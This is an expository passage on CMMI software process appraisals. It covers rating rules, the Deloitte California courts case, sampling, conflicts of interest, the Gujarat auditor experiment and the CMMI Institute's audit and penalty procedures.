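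In harder cases, no formula determines the result, so the team has to use its judgment. Suppose the firm's four sampled projects all have to estimate their work, and the team grades two of them fully implemented, one largely and one partially. The team then has to decide whether the fourth project's problem is serious enough to lower the whole unit to "partially". If the team decides it is, the firm won't get its level.

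### From grades to a level

A unit satisfies a goal under SCAMPI if it has fully or largely implemented every practice under that goal and the weaknesses the team noted do not, taken together, seriously harm the goal. The second condition means that many small weaknesses can add up to a failure. The unit satisfies a process area if it satisfies all of its goals, and it reaches a maturity level if it satisfies every process area that applies at that level and below.

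One partially implemented practice can keep a unit from getting the level, however high its average score. For example, if we scored a fully implemented practice as 3 points, a largely implemented one as 2 and a partially implemented one as 1, a unit that had largely implemented all 100 practices it needed would average 2.00. A second unit that had fully implemented 99 of the same 100 and partially implemented one would average 2.98. The first can get the level, provided its many weaknesses don't add up to serious harm, but the second can't.

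The argument for such a strict rule is that the practices depend on each other. Good estimates are of little use if nobody compares them with what happened, and an average would allow a unit to skip practices it finds unpleasant or expensive. The drawback is that the final result shows little about how close a unit came. A single borderline grade can also determine that result, which puts a lot of pressure on the team when the client has a contract at stake.

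### The California court system

Most appraisal reports stay with the sponsor. One that became public shows how a project can do most things well and still fail.

Deloitte Consulting had been building a case management system for California's trial courts since 2007. By 2011 the system had about 6 million lines of code and roughly 350 people working on it. Serious quality problems had emerged around the end of 2009, just before acceptance testing, and delayed the project by about a year. The courts now wanted to know whether Deloitte had used proper development processes.

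The customer commissioned this appraisal, which is unusual. The sponsor was the director of the courts' program office, and the four-person team came from an outside firm, Integrated System Diagnostics. Three of the four were lead appraisers, two of them certified for high maturity. State law required an independent assessment, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CCMS Independent Third Party Quality Assurance Reports* (2011), and a second company reviewed the software itself. Deloitte was therefore not paying for its own rating, but the courts also had an interest in the outcome because they had to convince the legislature that the system was nearly ready.

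The team spent five days on site in August 2011. It covered 17 process areas, all those for levels 2 and 3 except supplier agreement management. Each area had its own specific practices plus the same 12 generic practices, which cover planning, monitoring and auditing the process itself. There were 336 practices in total, 204 of them generic. If the team worked eight hours a day, it had about seven minutes per practice, including interviews and discussion, although it may have read some documents beforehand.

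| Grade | Practices | Share | Good enough for level 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 255 | 75.9% | Yes |
| Largely implemented | 27 | 8.0% | Yes |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 16.1% | No |
| Not implemented | 0 | 0% | No |

Of the practices in the model, 282, or 84 percent, passed, and the team found at least some sign of every one. The project still did not reach level 3, because the other 54 practices blocked the goals they belonged to, and even one such practice would have been enough to prevent it.

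The team identified three generic practices as partially implemented: monitoring the process from day to day, auditing whether people follow it, and collecting lessons for later work. Every process area includes all three, so a project-wide weakness in one of them can count against many areas. The team estimated that Deloitte would satisfy 12 of the 17 areas if it fixed these general problems, which would still not have been enough for level 3.

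The details make the result look less like a technicality. The project's measurement plan set thresholds at which managers should have acted, such as when the schedule slipped too far, but managers weren't using them. The project had started a store of data from its own work but added almost nothing to it for years. Deloitte had to rely on best guesses rather than past figures when it replanned the project in 2010. Internal audits took place around 2008, then stopped for several years. By the team's rule of thumb, a project of this size would have the equivalent of 17.5 people on quality assurance, or about nine in its current phase. Deloitte had too few people on quality assurance to revive the audits properly.

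These are mostly the things that separate level 3 from level 2. The project tracked its work closely, but only through constant effort by many people, and it learned little from its own history. The team described the project's management as reactive and typical of level 2. Deloitte may also have lost some credit through poor preparation. The team received a lot of evidence on configuration management (the control of versions and changes) very late in the appraisal, and thought Deloitte could have done better in that area by preparing earlier.

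The team assessed the risk of future problems as well as the maturity level. A customer who heard only that Deloitte was not at level 3 would not know which problems were urgent. The team rated only 14 of the 336 practices as high risk for the project, 55 as medium and 267 as low. It judged that weakness in verification, which includes reviews of colleagues' work, posed a low risk to the business, but said Deloitte would have to fix it to reach level 3.

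The Judicial Council of California sent both reports to the legislature's budget committees with a letter that described Deloitte more mildly, as largely, though not entirely, in line with level 3. The company that examined the software had run 82 test scripts and concluded that the system would perform as designed. The two findings are compatible, since a disorderly project can produce working software if it spends enough on testing.

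The Judicial Council stopped the statewide rollout in March 2012, mainly because the courts could not afford it, so nobody found out which finding was the better guide.

### What changed in 2018

Version 2.0 of the model came with a new appraisal method, which was no longer called SCAMPI. Process areas became practice areas. The grades kept their meaning but are now worded with "met", as in "largely met".

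Each practice area now has numbered groups of practices instead of specific and generic goals, and a maturity level requires certain areas up to a certain group. *How do maturity levels work in CMMI* (2018), a post on a lead appraiser's blog, reports that in the first release of version 2.0, level 4 added a fourth group in five practice areas, including planning and governance, and level 5 added a fifth group in two. Each level still includes the requirements of the levels below it. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Content Changes* (2023) shows that version 3.0 kept this structure and adjusted the content. For example, version 3.0 created a level 4 group in a sixth area, with a practice that requires organizations to develop their ability to use statistics.

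The biggest change in the method was that the unit no longer chooses which projects are appraised. *CMMI V2.0 Appraisals* (2018), a consultant's blog post from the time, says the aim was to remove bias from the selection. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal Random Sample Generation Policy* (2025), which took effect in January 2019, sets out the rules. The lead appraiser sends the Institute a list of the unit's projects and support functions, and the Institute's software draws a random sample. The sample also determines which practice areas the team examines in each project. Sampling factors still matter, and the January 2024 edition of the MDD contains requirements for them, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Resource Center*.

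A random draw is a real improvement over letting a unit show its best work. But the policy leaves some room for choice:

- The lead appraiser may reject the first sample and then the second. The third is binding, but a lead appraiser who can't accept it may open a new appraisal record and start again.
- The sponsor may ask for a particular project to be in the sample. The lead appraiser may also add projects later, as long as they were on the original list.
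- The software can only draw from the list it receives. If the unit leaves a troubled project off, no draw will find it.

The rejections could let a firm keep a weak project out of the sample. Suppose one of the firm's 12 projects is in poor shape and each sample contains four. If every project has the same chance of selection and the draws are independent, the bad project appears in any one draw with probability 1/3, and in all three draws with probability 1/27. A firm determined to avoid it would therefore succeed about 96 percent of the time, without starting again. The policy sets no conditions for a rejection, but it refers to the MDD for further requirements, which may make this harder.

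The unit also knows the sample well in advance. The CMMI Institute's *Randomly Generated Samples* (2023) requires the lead appraiser to request it between 60 and 35 days before the conduct phase and accept it at least 30 days before. The staff need that time to gather evidence, but a month is also long enough to write documents that should already have existed. Under CMMI Institute guidance, the team is responsible for checking the integrity of every piece of evidence and tracing it to the sampled work. A lead appraiser who finds fraudulent evidence should refer the matter to the Institute. When the lead appraiser doesn't speak the unit's language, the appraisal depends heavily on the interpreter's skill and objectivity. This must happen often, since nearly four fifths of appraised units are in China.

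A sustainment appraisal, the smaller check that extends an existing rating, samples only projects from the preceding benchmark appraisal. A project left out of that benchmark therefore goes unexamined until the next one, which can be about nine years away.

Units now also need a performance report. ITG's *CMMI V2.0 Manager View*, a page by a consulting firm, describes it as a new requirement in version 2.0, built around selected performance objectives. According to the CMMI Institute's 2025 technical report, the appraisal team completes and verifies it. The report is meant to connect the rating to results, such as fewer defects or more punctual deliveries, which SCAMPI did not require. ISACA's *Four New CMMI Adoption Pieces Available for Community* reports that organizations consistently achieved 84 percent of more than 33,000 objectives from 2019 to 2022, and that every benchmark appraisal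 includes an independent check of the results against the level. The 84 percent figure is weaker evidence of good performance than it sounds, because a company that sets itself easy targets will meet most of them.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Institute began to allow appraisals by video call. A remote team can read the same documents and question the same people, but it has less control over interviews because it can't see who else is in the room or what is on the interviewee's second screen.

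### Where the team still decides

Even when a computer draws the sample, an appraisal depends on judgment at almost every step. Someone has to decide whether the Boston office works differently from the Indianapolis office. A team member has to decide whether a two-page test plan is adequate for a small project, and whether a missing signature is a weakness or too trivial to count. For practices at levels 4 and 5, someone also has to judge whether a unit's statistics are meaningful. When projects disagree, the team chooses the unit's grade, and at the end it decides how much harm the weaknesses do together.

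Rules can't remove these decisions without making the model useless for firms that work in unusual ways, but they can make the decisions visible. The current method does this more than the old one. The CMMI Institute's *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations* requires lead appraisers to submit the grade of every practice in every sampled project, along with the strengths and weaknesses behind it. A reviewer can then ask why a project with three listed weaknesses still received "largely met". The Institute found that many lead appraisers were sending the grades without these findings, and that some were unwilling to summarize their evidence when asked.

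A written reason for a grade doesn't show that other people would have reached the same grade. In its appraisal in Santa Ana, California, Integrated System Diagnostics stated for each of the 17 process areas that a similarly experienced team would very likely have documented the same issues. That may well have been right, but no second team repeated the appraisal to check.

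## The code of conduct and conflicts of interest

Appraisals depend on judgment at many points, so the scheme also has rules of conduct for the people who make those judgments. The main ones are in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Code of Professional Conduct* (2025). The Code forbids outright dishonesty, such as inventing evidence. It is more lenient about conflicts of interest, which people should avoid if they can and otherwise disclose and manage.

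### What the Code requires

The first version of the Code dates from 2015. Version 3.0, from 12 June 2025, mainly updated it for the Institute's new corporate name. It has six principles:

- Professionalism: keep agreements, and treat customers and competitors honestly.
- Objectivity: avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them, and disclose and manage any that remain.
- Confidentiality: protect what customers reveal.
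- Adherence to CMMI materials and methods: use the model and the appraisal method as the Institute wrote and teaches them.
- Information integrity: report results completely and accurately, and take steps to check that nobody has falsified the data.
- Respect for intellectual property: don't copy or repackage the Institute's material without permission.

The Code binds partners, CMMI certificate holders, registered interpreters, and anyone licensed to read the model. It also binds the sponsor of an appraisal and the coordinator who gathers evidence inside the firm. This matters because even an honest lead appraiser can receive documents that the client wrote shortly before the appraisal.

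Several of the Code's detailed practices protect ratings directly. Nobody may make assertions about a maturity level before or during an appraisal, so a partner that advertises "level 3 guaranteed" is in breach. Nobody may coach people to give false or misleading information, create documents that the organization doesn't use, or knowingly overlook evidence. People may not stand in for someone else on the team or in an interview, or fill in another person's feedback form.

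A consultant may presumably help a project manager explain how she tracks risks, but may not supply her with risks she never tracked. The ban on predicting results is harder to apply strictly, since a client that pays for a rehearsal mostly wants to know whether it would pass.

The Code defines a conflict of interest as competing priorities, loyalties or commitments that could compromise someone's objectivity. Anyone unsure whether something is a conflict can request a disclosure form or ask the CMMI Institute beforehand, which its *Our Commitment to Quality* page calls "preventive clarification". If a conflict is unavoidable, the lead appraiser must disclose it, act to reduce its effect, and record both the conflict and the remedy in the appraisal plan.

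The Code requires conflicts to be disclosed to, among others, the appraiser's own organization, the Institute and the customer. It defines the customer as whoever ordered the service, which is usually the firm under appraisal. If that firm bought a year of consulting from the appraiser's employer, it already knows about the conflict, but the government agency that will rely on the rating does not, and the Code doesn't name the agency among those who must be told. The agency is arguably an "affected stakeholder", a phrase the Code also uses, but a lead appraiser often doesn't know which buyers will read the rating.

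### The client chooses and pays

The most important conflict of interest affects almost every appraisal, because the organization that wants the rating also pays the partner. It also chooses the partner, under PA003, the sponsor policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025) series.

Suppose a software firm needs level 3 to bid for a contract and talks to two partners, one known for strictness and the other for giving clients the benefit of the doubt. If the contracting agency accepts a rating from either, the firm has little reason to choose the strict one. The lenient partner can win the business without lying or taking a bribe, just by resolving borderline cases in the client's favor, since one borderline practice can decide a level.

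The prospect of later work adds to the pressure. Ratings expire, so a client will need another appraisal and may want training or consulting in between. A lead appraiser who reports that the client missed its target risks losing that work.

Other pressures favor an honest appraisal. The Institute can audit the appraisal, lead appraisers can lose their livelihood if they lose the certificate, and most people don't like to sign false reports. Some clients also want a demanding appraiser because they hope to learn something. Judging how well these pressures work requires evidence beyond the Code itself.

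Under PA003, the sponsor is to work with the lead appraiser to prevent conflicts and to see that the appraisal plan deals with any that remain. The sponsor is a strange choice for this job because he or she represents the organization that wants the rating and has no reason to object to an appraiser who is too friendly.

### Rating one's own employer

Until version 1.2 of the model, a lead appraiser could rate the company that employed him. Defense AT&L reported in 2007 that a lead appraiser could no longer grant a level to his own organization in a formal appraisal it sponsored. The Defense Department and its industry partners made this change as part of a wider effort to restore confidence in the ratings. The other members of the appraisal team could still be employees.

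Henry Schneider, a lead appraiser who wrote a blog about the method, could not find this rule in the rulebook or in the SEI's requirements for appraisal methods. Other lead appraisers eventually pointed him to a list of frequently asked questions on the SEI's website, which he quoted in *Appraising Your Own Organization* (Schneider, 2008).

That text was narrower than the short version suggests. It required a lead appraiser from an "external, third-party organization" only if the result would become public or support a bid for Defense Department work. The external organization could be another part of the same company, such as headquarters or a different division, as long as it was under separate management. An aerospace group could send a lead appraiser from its head office to rate its missile division, even though both belonged to the parent company that wanted the contract.

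The old SEI code, which Schneider also quoted, had almost the same wording on conflicts of interest as the current one. One anonymous reader complained that the SEI "routinely" allowed lead appraisers to rate organizations where they had installed the processes. Schneider disagreed and cited the code, but added that lead appraisers had to identify and report their own conflicts because the SEI lacked the time and money to police each one. The anonymous comment is poor evidence of what was routine, but Schneider's remark about self-reporting is more informative because he was defending the system.

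The current Code treats evaluating "one's own work or one's organization's work" as an inherent conflict that people must disclose and reduce, but it does not outright ban rating one's own employer. The Method Definition Document, which the Code tells lead appraisers to follow, may well be stricter. It isn't freely available, but a buyer who wants to know can ask the Institute.

### How much help is too much

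Consulting raises a harder problem than employment because it comes in degrees. In his 2007 report for the SEI, Hayes called some things very clear. People should not appraise their own work, and someone who wrote a process could not appraise it. He then listed four questions that the SEI had not settled:

- How much coaching can someone give a client before crossing the line?
- How much training is too much?
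- Can an appraiser stay objective after a series of informal appraisals of the same client?
- Can someone who has consulted for a client sit on the team that rates it?

The third question is probably the most difficult. A lead appraiser might visit a firm three times in a year, listing its weaknesses each time, and the firm corrects them. Although she hasn't written any of the firm's processes, she comes close to appraising her own work when she returns for the real appraisal, because a low grade would suggest that her advice was bad or that she had missed something on the earlier visits.

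Hayes promised that the SEI would improve its policy. Two years later, in *Can the Same Firm Provide CMMI Consulting & SCAMPI A Services?* (2009), Schneider told a reader that the same firm could provide both. Even the same lead appraiser could do both for one client, provided that he and the partner reported any conflict to the SEI. Lead appraisers still had to avoid appraising their own work. Dalton (2011), another lead appraiser, applied the same distinction to team members. He thought that a contractor who had written a firm's processes should stay off the team, but that a CMMI consultant could probably join it.

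This distinction is not entirely clear, because a good consultant changes how a client works whether or not he drafts the documents. If he tells a firm to hold a monthly risk review and a manager writes that down, the manager is the author, but the consultant has as much reason to think the review is a good idea as if he had written it himself.

Current policy still allows one firm to consult for a client and appraise it. The Code doesn't prohibit this, require a waiting period between the two jobs, or limit the amount of coaching or training. It also doesn't define adequate mitigation. A partner might send a lead appraiser who has never worked with the client, or fill the team with outsiders, but the appraiser and the outsiders would still work for a company that earns money from the client's success. American law is stricter about financial auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002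 after a series of accounting scandals, restricts the other services they may sell to companies they audit.

The CMMI Institute's *Working with Consultancies* (2018) gives more specific advice about separate consulting firms. The partner must have its own written contract with the appraised organization, because a consultancy standing between the two would create an "unavoidable conflict of interest". The lead appraiser must meet the sponsor in person and can't leave that meeting to the consultant. The Institute's *Quality Tips* page, however, gives the document's release date as May 2023 and warns that some older tips on the page may be out of date.

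Staff of the consultancy may join the appraisal team, even though the Institute admits that the resulting conflict may be impossible to mitigate properly. The lead appraiser has to interview them, check who they are without relying on the consultancy's word, and document each conflict and its remedy. The Institute is more worried about the consultancy's in-house interpreters, who can improve answers as they translate them for the lead appraiser. It strongly recommends using an interpreter from the partner or a third company, and suggests checking the translation with software.

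In one audited appraisal, the consultancy working with the client had also provided team members. They had told the lead appraiser they had more than 25 years of combined experience, but when the CMMI Institute's auditor met them, most were very young and unlikely to have that much. The Institute's *Appraisal Teams* uses the case as a warning to screen people better. The case also suggests why screening may be weak. Lead appraisers sometimes get their clients through consultancies, and a consultancy that can send more clients next year may matter more to a lead appraiser than any single client does. This can make it awkward to ask the consultancy's staff for identity papers.

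### An experiment with pollution auditors

Disclosing a conflict of interest works if somebody reads the disclosure and can act on it. The alternative is to remove the conflict by changing who chooses and pays the appraiser. The best evidence on this comes from environmental auditing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India.

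Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom they chose and paid. The rules included serious safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm had to give up a plant after three years in a row. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

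Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
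3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so Duflo and colleagues could compare reports with measurements in both groups.

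Under the old rules, auditors' reports badly understated pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, including 73 percent at between 75 and 100 percent of it. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did in their back-checks.

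The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm's reports were 18 points less likely to show compliance when it had been assigned at random and paid from the pool. These firms had the same people, training and certificates under both systems, so the result doesn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

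About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules. The drop came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The estimate for average pollution is less certain than the one for honest reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme one percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

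The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which one produced the effect. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without back-checks would mostly just enrich auditors, and back-checks alone wouldn't stop plants from looking for a lenient auditor. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that the effect might fade over time if auditors and checkers began to collude.

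### How CMMI compares

CMMI has little of the Gujarat package:

| Feature in Gujarat | In CMMI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of the auditor | No. The organization selects the partner. |
| Fixed payment from a central pool | No. The organization pays the partner it selected. |
| Repeat measurements at random | In part. The Institute audits some appraisals, at random or for specific reasons. |
| Higher pay for accuracy | No sign of it in the Code or the policy on sponsors. |

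The CMMI Institute's audits are the closest match to the back-checks in Gujarat, which produced a second number to compare with the first. Under PA003, sponsors must give auditors access to documents and interviewees, and auditors can check whether the evidence is authentic. According to the Institute's audit guide, they also assess whether the lead appraiser can recognize signs of fraud. But the audits examine how the lead appraiser worked, and no second team rates the unit from scratch.

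CMMI also selects projects for appraisal at random, which the Gujarat reform didn't need to do. Random selection doesn't stop a client from choosing a lenient appraiser to judge those projects.

There are good reasons not to apply the Gujarat figures to CMMI appraisals. Nobody has shown that CMMI ratings are wrong nearly as often as pollution reports were in Gujarat. A pollution reading also has a true value, which a second instrument can roughly measure ten days later. But if two appraisal teams disagree about whether a test plan is adequate, one of them may be biased, or both may be honest and the model vague. An accuracy bonus would be unfair until someone had measured how often honest teams disagree, and it might be harmful, because lead appraisers might learn to guess what the checkers would say.

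Pay is another difference. The old price in Gujarat didn't cover the cost of the measurements, so part of the improvement may have come from paying enough for the work. That part would carry over to CMMI only if competition has pushed the price of appraisals below the cost of a careful job. The regulator in Gujarat could also cut off a plant's electricity, while the CMMI Institute runs a voluntary scheme. If the Institute imposed appraisers on clients, some would leave for another standard.

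Repeat appraisals would also be expensive. At the 2025 volume, repeating 20 percent of appraisals would add about 1,000 a year, each with a team on site for days. A cheaper check could have a second team grade a few practices in one or two projects, using the same documents and new interviews. That wouldn't confirm the level, but it would show which lead appraisers regularly grade higher than their colleagues.

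Random assignment looks more practical. The Institute already chooses the observer for every candidate lead appraiser. It could choose the partner for each benchmark appraisal in much the same way, perhaps by drawing three qualified partners at random and letting the client pick one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, so one partner might keep a client for a benchmark appraisal and the sustainment appraisal after it.

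### The case for letting clients choose

Client choice has advantages. Partners compete on price, which matters to many clients because most appraised units are small. A client can also look for a lead appraiser who understands its work. An appraiser who has spent a career on banking software may not recognize good practice in a team that writes flight controls, and may grade it low because it is unfamiliar.

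Confidentiality is another reason, because an appraisal team reads internal plans and hears employees describe what goes wrong. The Code and a signed agreement protect this information, but a company may still want to know who will see it, especially if the lead appraiser also consults for its competitors. For classified work, a random draw might select someone who isn't allowed on site.

The best argument for allowing an appraiser who already knows the firm is that an appraisal is meant to help the firm improve. The CMMI Institute says in its introduction to the older method that organizations benefit from a level only when they aim at business goals rather than at the level itself. A firm that wants to improve has good reason to hire a demanding appraiser and tell her the truth, and she may be more useful if she has known the firm for years. Employees will probably admit less if they see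 the team as outside inspectors.

That argument is strong when the firm is the main user of the result, but much weaker when the firm needs the level to win a contract, because it then gains from a high level whether or not it has earned it. The SEI's independence rule made this distinction by applying only to results that would become public or support a defense bid. The Institute could do the same by leaving evaluation appraisals entirely to the firm and assigning lead appraisers only for ratings that firms want to publish or use in bids.

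Buyers don't have to wait for such a reform. PA003 allows an outside organization to underwrite an appraisal for procurement, as California's courts did for Deloitte's project, although other passages are written as if the appraised organization picks the partner and pays. The price of an appraisal is small compared with the cost of choosing the wrong supplier for a large contract, though it may not be for a small one. An agency with twenty bidders can't appraise them all, but it could appraise the likely winner before signing.

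## How appraisals are audited and appraisers disciplined

Few buyers will commission their own appraisals, so most depend on the CMMI Institute to catch an inaccurate rating. The Institute reviews the records of every appraisal before it accepts the result, and it audits some appraisals more closely. It can also discipline the people responsible, up to a permanent ban.

### The 30-day review

When an appraisal team gives a software firm level 5, the level is only provisional. When the SEI oversaw appraisals, lead appraisers often handed clients a paper that looked like a certificate. According to the blog post *Does the SEI issue any certificates?* (2009), it came with the caveat that the result depended on the SEI's own quality audit. The CMMI Institute still reserves the right to reject any result.

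On 2 March 2026, the lead appraiser submits the record, including the grade of every practice in every sampled project. The Institute's quality management staff check it against the model, the appraisal method, the Code and the partner's agreements. This standard review takes up to 30 days.

The reviewers mostly work from the lead appraiser's written record. They can see when the list of interviewees doesn't match the sampled projects, but not whether a consultant rehearsed the answers with the interviewees. They also have a lot to read. *CMMI Impact*, a set of SEI slides (Carleton, 2009), reports that the number of appraisals grew by 1,021 in 2008. The 5,120 appraisals in 2025 averaged about 20 per working day.

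Some poor paperwork gets through review. When the CMMI Institute analyzed the performance reports for its 2026 technical report, it had to discard 1.8 percent of the information as incomplete, inaccurate, inconsistent or badly defined. The technical report covers approved appraisals, so the reviewers had apparently accepted these records. The share is small, and a badly defined target doesn't make a maturity level wrong, but a review of records should be best at finding faults like these.

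### What leads to an audit

An audit goes beyond the submitted record. The CMMI Institute's audit guide gives several reasons for opening one:

- random selection, which takes schedules and the availability of auditors into account
- a complaint or a report of unethical conduct
- a pattern that suggests a lead appraiser misunderstands the model or the method
- conflicting data in the submitted record
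- a request, for example from the sponsor
- a wish to mentor a lead appraiser or to see how a new release of the model works in practice

The Institute can open an audit at any stage, from planning to after the standard review. Sponsors must therefore keep the evidence for as long as the rating is valid.

The guide describes three kinds of appraisal audit, which the Institute can combine or adapt:

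| Audit | What the auditor does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Directed interview | Questions the lead appraiser in depth about one main concern | The standard review has raised an unusual or complicated problem |
| Desktop | Reads documents that the team accepted as evidence and checks whether they support the grades and the level | The Institute doubts the team's judgments |
| Intensive | Observes the entire appraisal live, or examines it in depth afterwards | The Institute wants to see how the lead appraiser works |

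The choice of audit matters because each kind can miss things that another would find. The CMMI Institute's *Data Sufficiency*, a notice to lead appraisers, describes several cases of clients presenting another organization's documents. A lead appraiser who hadn't noticed this couldn't report it in a directed interview. A desktop auditor might spot the wrong company name on a test plan. If the client had changed the name, the best chance of finding out would be to ask the supposed author about the plan, which is easiest in an intensive audit.

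A fourth kind, the quality improvement checkup, applies only to training courses. The auditor observes a randomly selected course and must not join in.

### From notice to decision

On 16 March a reviewer finds conflicting data in the firm's record, and the Institute opens a desktop audit. It notifies the lead appraiser and copies the partner. The lead appraiser has three days to acknowledge the notice and tell the sponsor. If the lead appraiser or the firm refuses the audit, the Institute rejects the result.

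Under PQ001, the audit policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Quality* (2025) series, the lead appraiser must supply the contract between the partner and the firm and help the auditor get documents from the firm. The Institute may also ask for proof of travel, such as a passport, an airline ticket or a hotel bill, which would help show whether the lead appraiser was on site as claimed. Audits are virtual unless the Institute agrees otherwise.

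The auditor must be a certified lead appraiser in the same domain, with at least ten years' experience in that role or equivalent experience in process improvement. For levels 4 and 5, the auditor also needs the high-maturity certificate. Some auditors are employees of ISACA, the Institute or a related company, and others are contractors. The Institute interviews and vets them all, and they must have no quality issues or unpaid invoices.

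The Institute pays for an audit unless the sponsor asked for it, so lead appraisers and clients don't pay for random audits. An observer's work on a candidate's first appraisal costs $22,550 at the Institute's listed rate. If a live audit costs about the same, auditing 5 percent of the 2025 appraisals live would cost the Institute about $5.8 million. Interviews and desktop audits are presumably much cheaper.

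The auditor must submit a report within two to five business days of finishing the audit. The auditor must state whether the appraisal followed the model, the method, the policies and the Code, and give an overall opinion of the lead appraiser's performance. The auditor must also report any reason to suspect unethical behavior and, if there were deficiencies, recommend remedial work or penalties. The report must recommend either accepting that the firm has reached its level or having the Institute review the result and possibly reject it.

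The auditor then discusses the report with the leaders of quality management and an expert who took no part in the audit. According to one passage in the guide, they make the final decision together, but another makes the Institute solely responsible for the outcome. In practice the auditor's opinion is probably only advisory. The lead appraiser should hear the result within 15 days according to one part of the guide and 15 business days according to another, so by 2 May or 8 May. By then the firm has waited about two months for a level it may need for a bid.

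Since November 2024, the Institute has been able to delay other appraisals by the same lead appraiser and the same partner when it opens an audit because of a quality or ethics concern. The delay can last until the audit ends. This gives the partner a strong reason to supervise its lead appraisers, since one suspicious appraisal can delay all its others. But it also hurts uninvolved clients and colleagues before anyone has established that there was a problem.

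### Why levels 4 and 5 get special attention

The Institute aims to audit as many appraisals as possible at every level, with special emphasis on levels 4 and 5. At these levels the appraisal team has to judge whether the firm uses statistics sensibly, and a chart can look impressive without being useful for management. In 2025 there were more than 1,200 appraisals at level 5 alone.

According to Defense AT&L, before the 2006 reforms some organizations applied statistics to a single small process, and others tried to apply them to everything. The model instead intended organizations to manage the processes that mattered most to their business. Hayes said in 2007 that level 4 was not about analyzing large amounts of data and that level 5 was not about isolated improvement projects.

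The audit policy lists a dozen typical errors at high maturity. One is using specification limits, which define what the customer will accept, in place of control limits, which come from the process's past results and show how much those results normally vary.

Say a firm's contract allows ten days to fix a fault, and its last ten fixes took 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 and 5 days. The average is 5 days. From one fix to the next, the time changed by 0.89 days on average. A standard formula for single measurements gives the control limits:

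average ± 2.66 × average change = 5 ± 2.66 × 0.89, or about 2.6 and 7.4 days

The next fix takes nine days. A manager who looks only at the contract sees no problem, because the limit is ten days, but one who uses control limits sees that something unusual has happened and looks for the cause. Perhaps the only person who understood that part of the code has left, in which case the next fix may take fifteen days.

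The mistake can also waste effort. If another firm normally takes 2 to 14 days to fix a fault, a 12-day fix breaks the contract but isn't unusual, so looking for what went wrong that week won't help. The firm has to change how it fixes faults in general or negotiate a different deadline.

A second error concerns process performance models, which use an organization's past data to predict how a process will turn out. The policy describes the faulty models as "deterministic as opposed to statistical or probabilistic", meaning they predict a single number without estimating how far off it might be.

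Suppose a firm has always found about two defects per thousand lines of code in final testing. It is writing 50,000 lines and wants no more than 120 defects. The simple model predicts 100, which is within the limit. But if results on similar projects are normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 20, the firm has about a 16 percent chance of exceeding 120.

The simple model also contains nothing that the project manager can change, which the policy lists as a separate error. A better model might include hours spent reviewing code. If the firm's data showed that an extra 100 hours of review would reduce expected defects to 80, with the same spread, the risk of missing the target would fall to about 2 percent. The manager could then decide whether the lower risk was worth 100 hours. Level 4 is supposed to make such decisions possible, so a lead appraiser who accepts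 the simple ratio is crediting the firm with an ability it doesn't have.

Auditors can find errors in a control chart or a model from documents, since a good statistician can explain what is wrong with either. It is harder to tell from documents whether managers used the model or a consultant built it for the appraisal.

### Penalties

Penalties for lead appraisers and partners come under PQ002, the corrective action policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Quality* (2025) series. It divides violations into four types:

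- Model: misinterpreting a practice or practice area.
- Method: leaving out a required step of the appraisal, or doing it wrongly.
- Policy: breaking any other CMMI policy.
- Ethics: breaking the Code.

One appraisal can involve several types of problem. For example, a lead appraiser might misinterpret the model by accepting specification limits as control limits, violate the method by letting an unqualified person join the team, and breach ethics by promising the client level 5 in advance.

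The Institute scores each case on intent, severity and the number of similar violations, and then applies professional judgment. The policy doesn't include the scoring table, so lead appraisers can't predict the penalty for a given mistake, and outsiders can't check whether similar cases lead to similar penalties.

The main penalties, from mildest to most severe, are:

1. A warning, usually for a first or minor violation.
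2. Coaching from the Institute's experts.
3. Probation, usually for three to six months. The lead appraiser can keep working, typically with a mentor who reports on progress.
4. Suspension, usually also for three to six months. The lead appraiser can't do the work that the suspended certificate covers, and the certificate disappears from the public partner directory.
5. Decertification, which is permanent. The person can't apply again.

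The Institute can also assign remedial work, take away renewal credits or reject the appraisal. Its experts aim to assess remedial work within ten days, and may suspend the lead appraiser's certificates in the meantime. A lead appraiser who needs further help after that must pay for it at the same rates as for an observation.

When the Institute decertifies a lead appraiser, it may also end the license of the appraiser's partner. The partner's other lead appraisers can then look for a new partner, if the Institute allows it. Like the freeze on appraisals, the threat of losing its license makes the partner answerable for appraisers it might otherwise leave alone as long as they bring in business.

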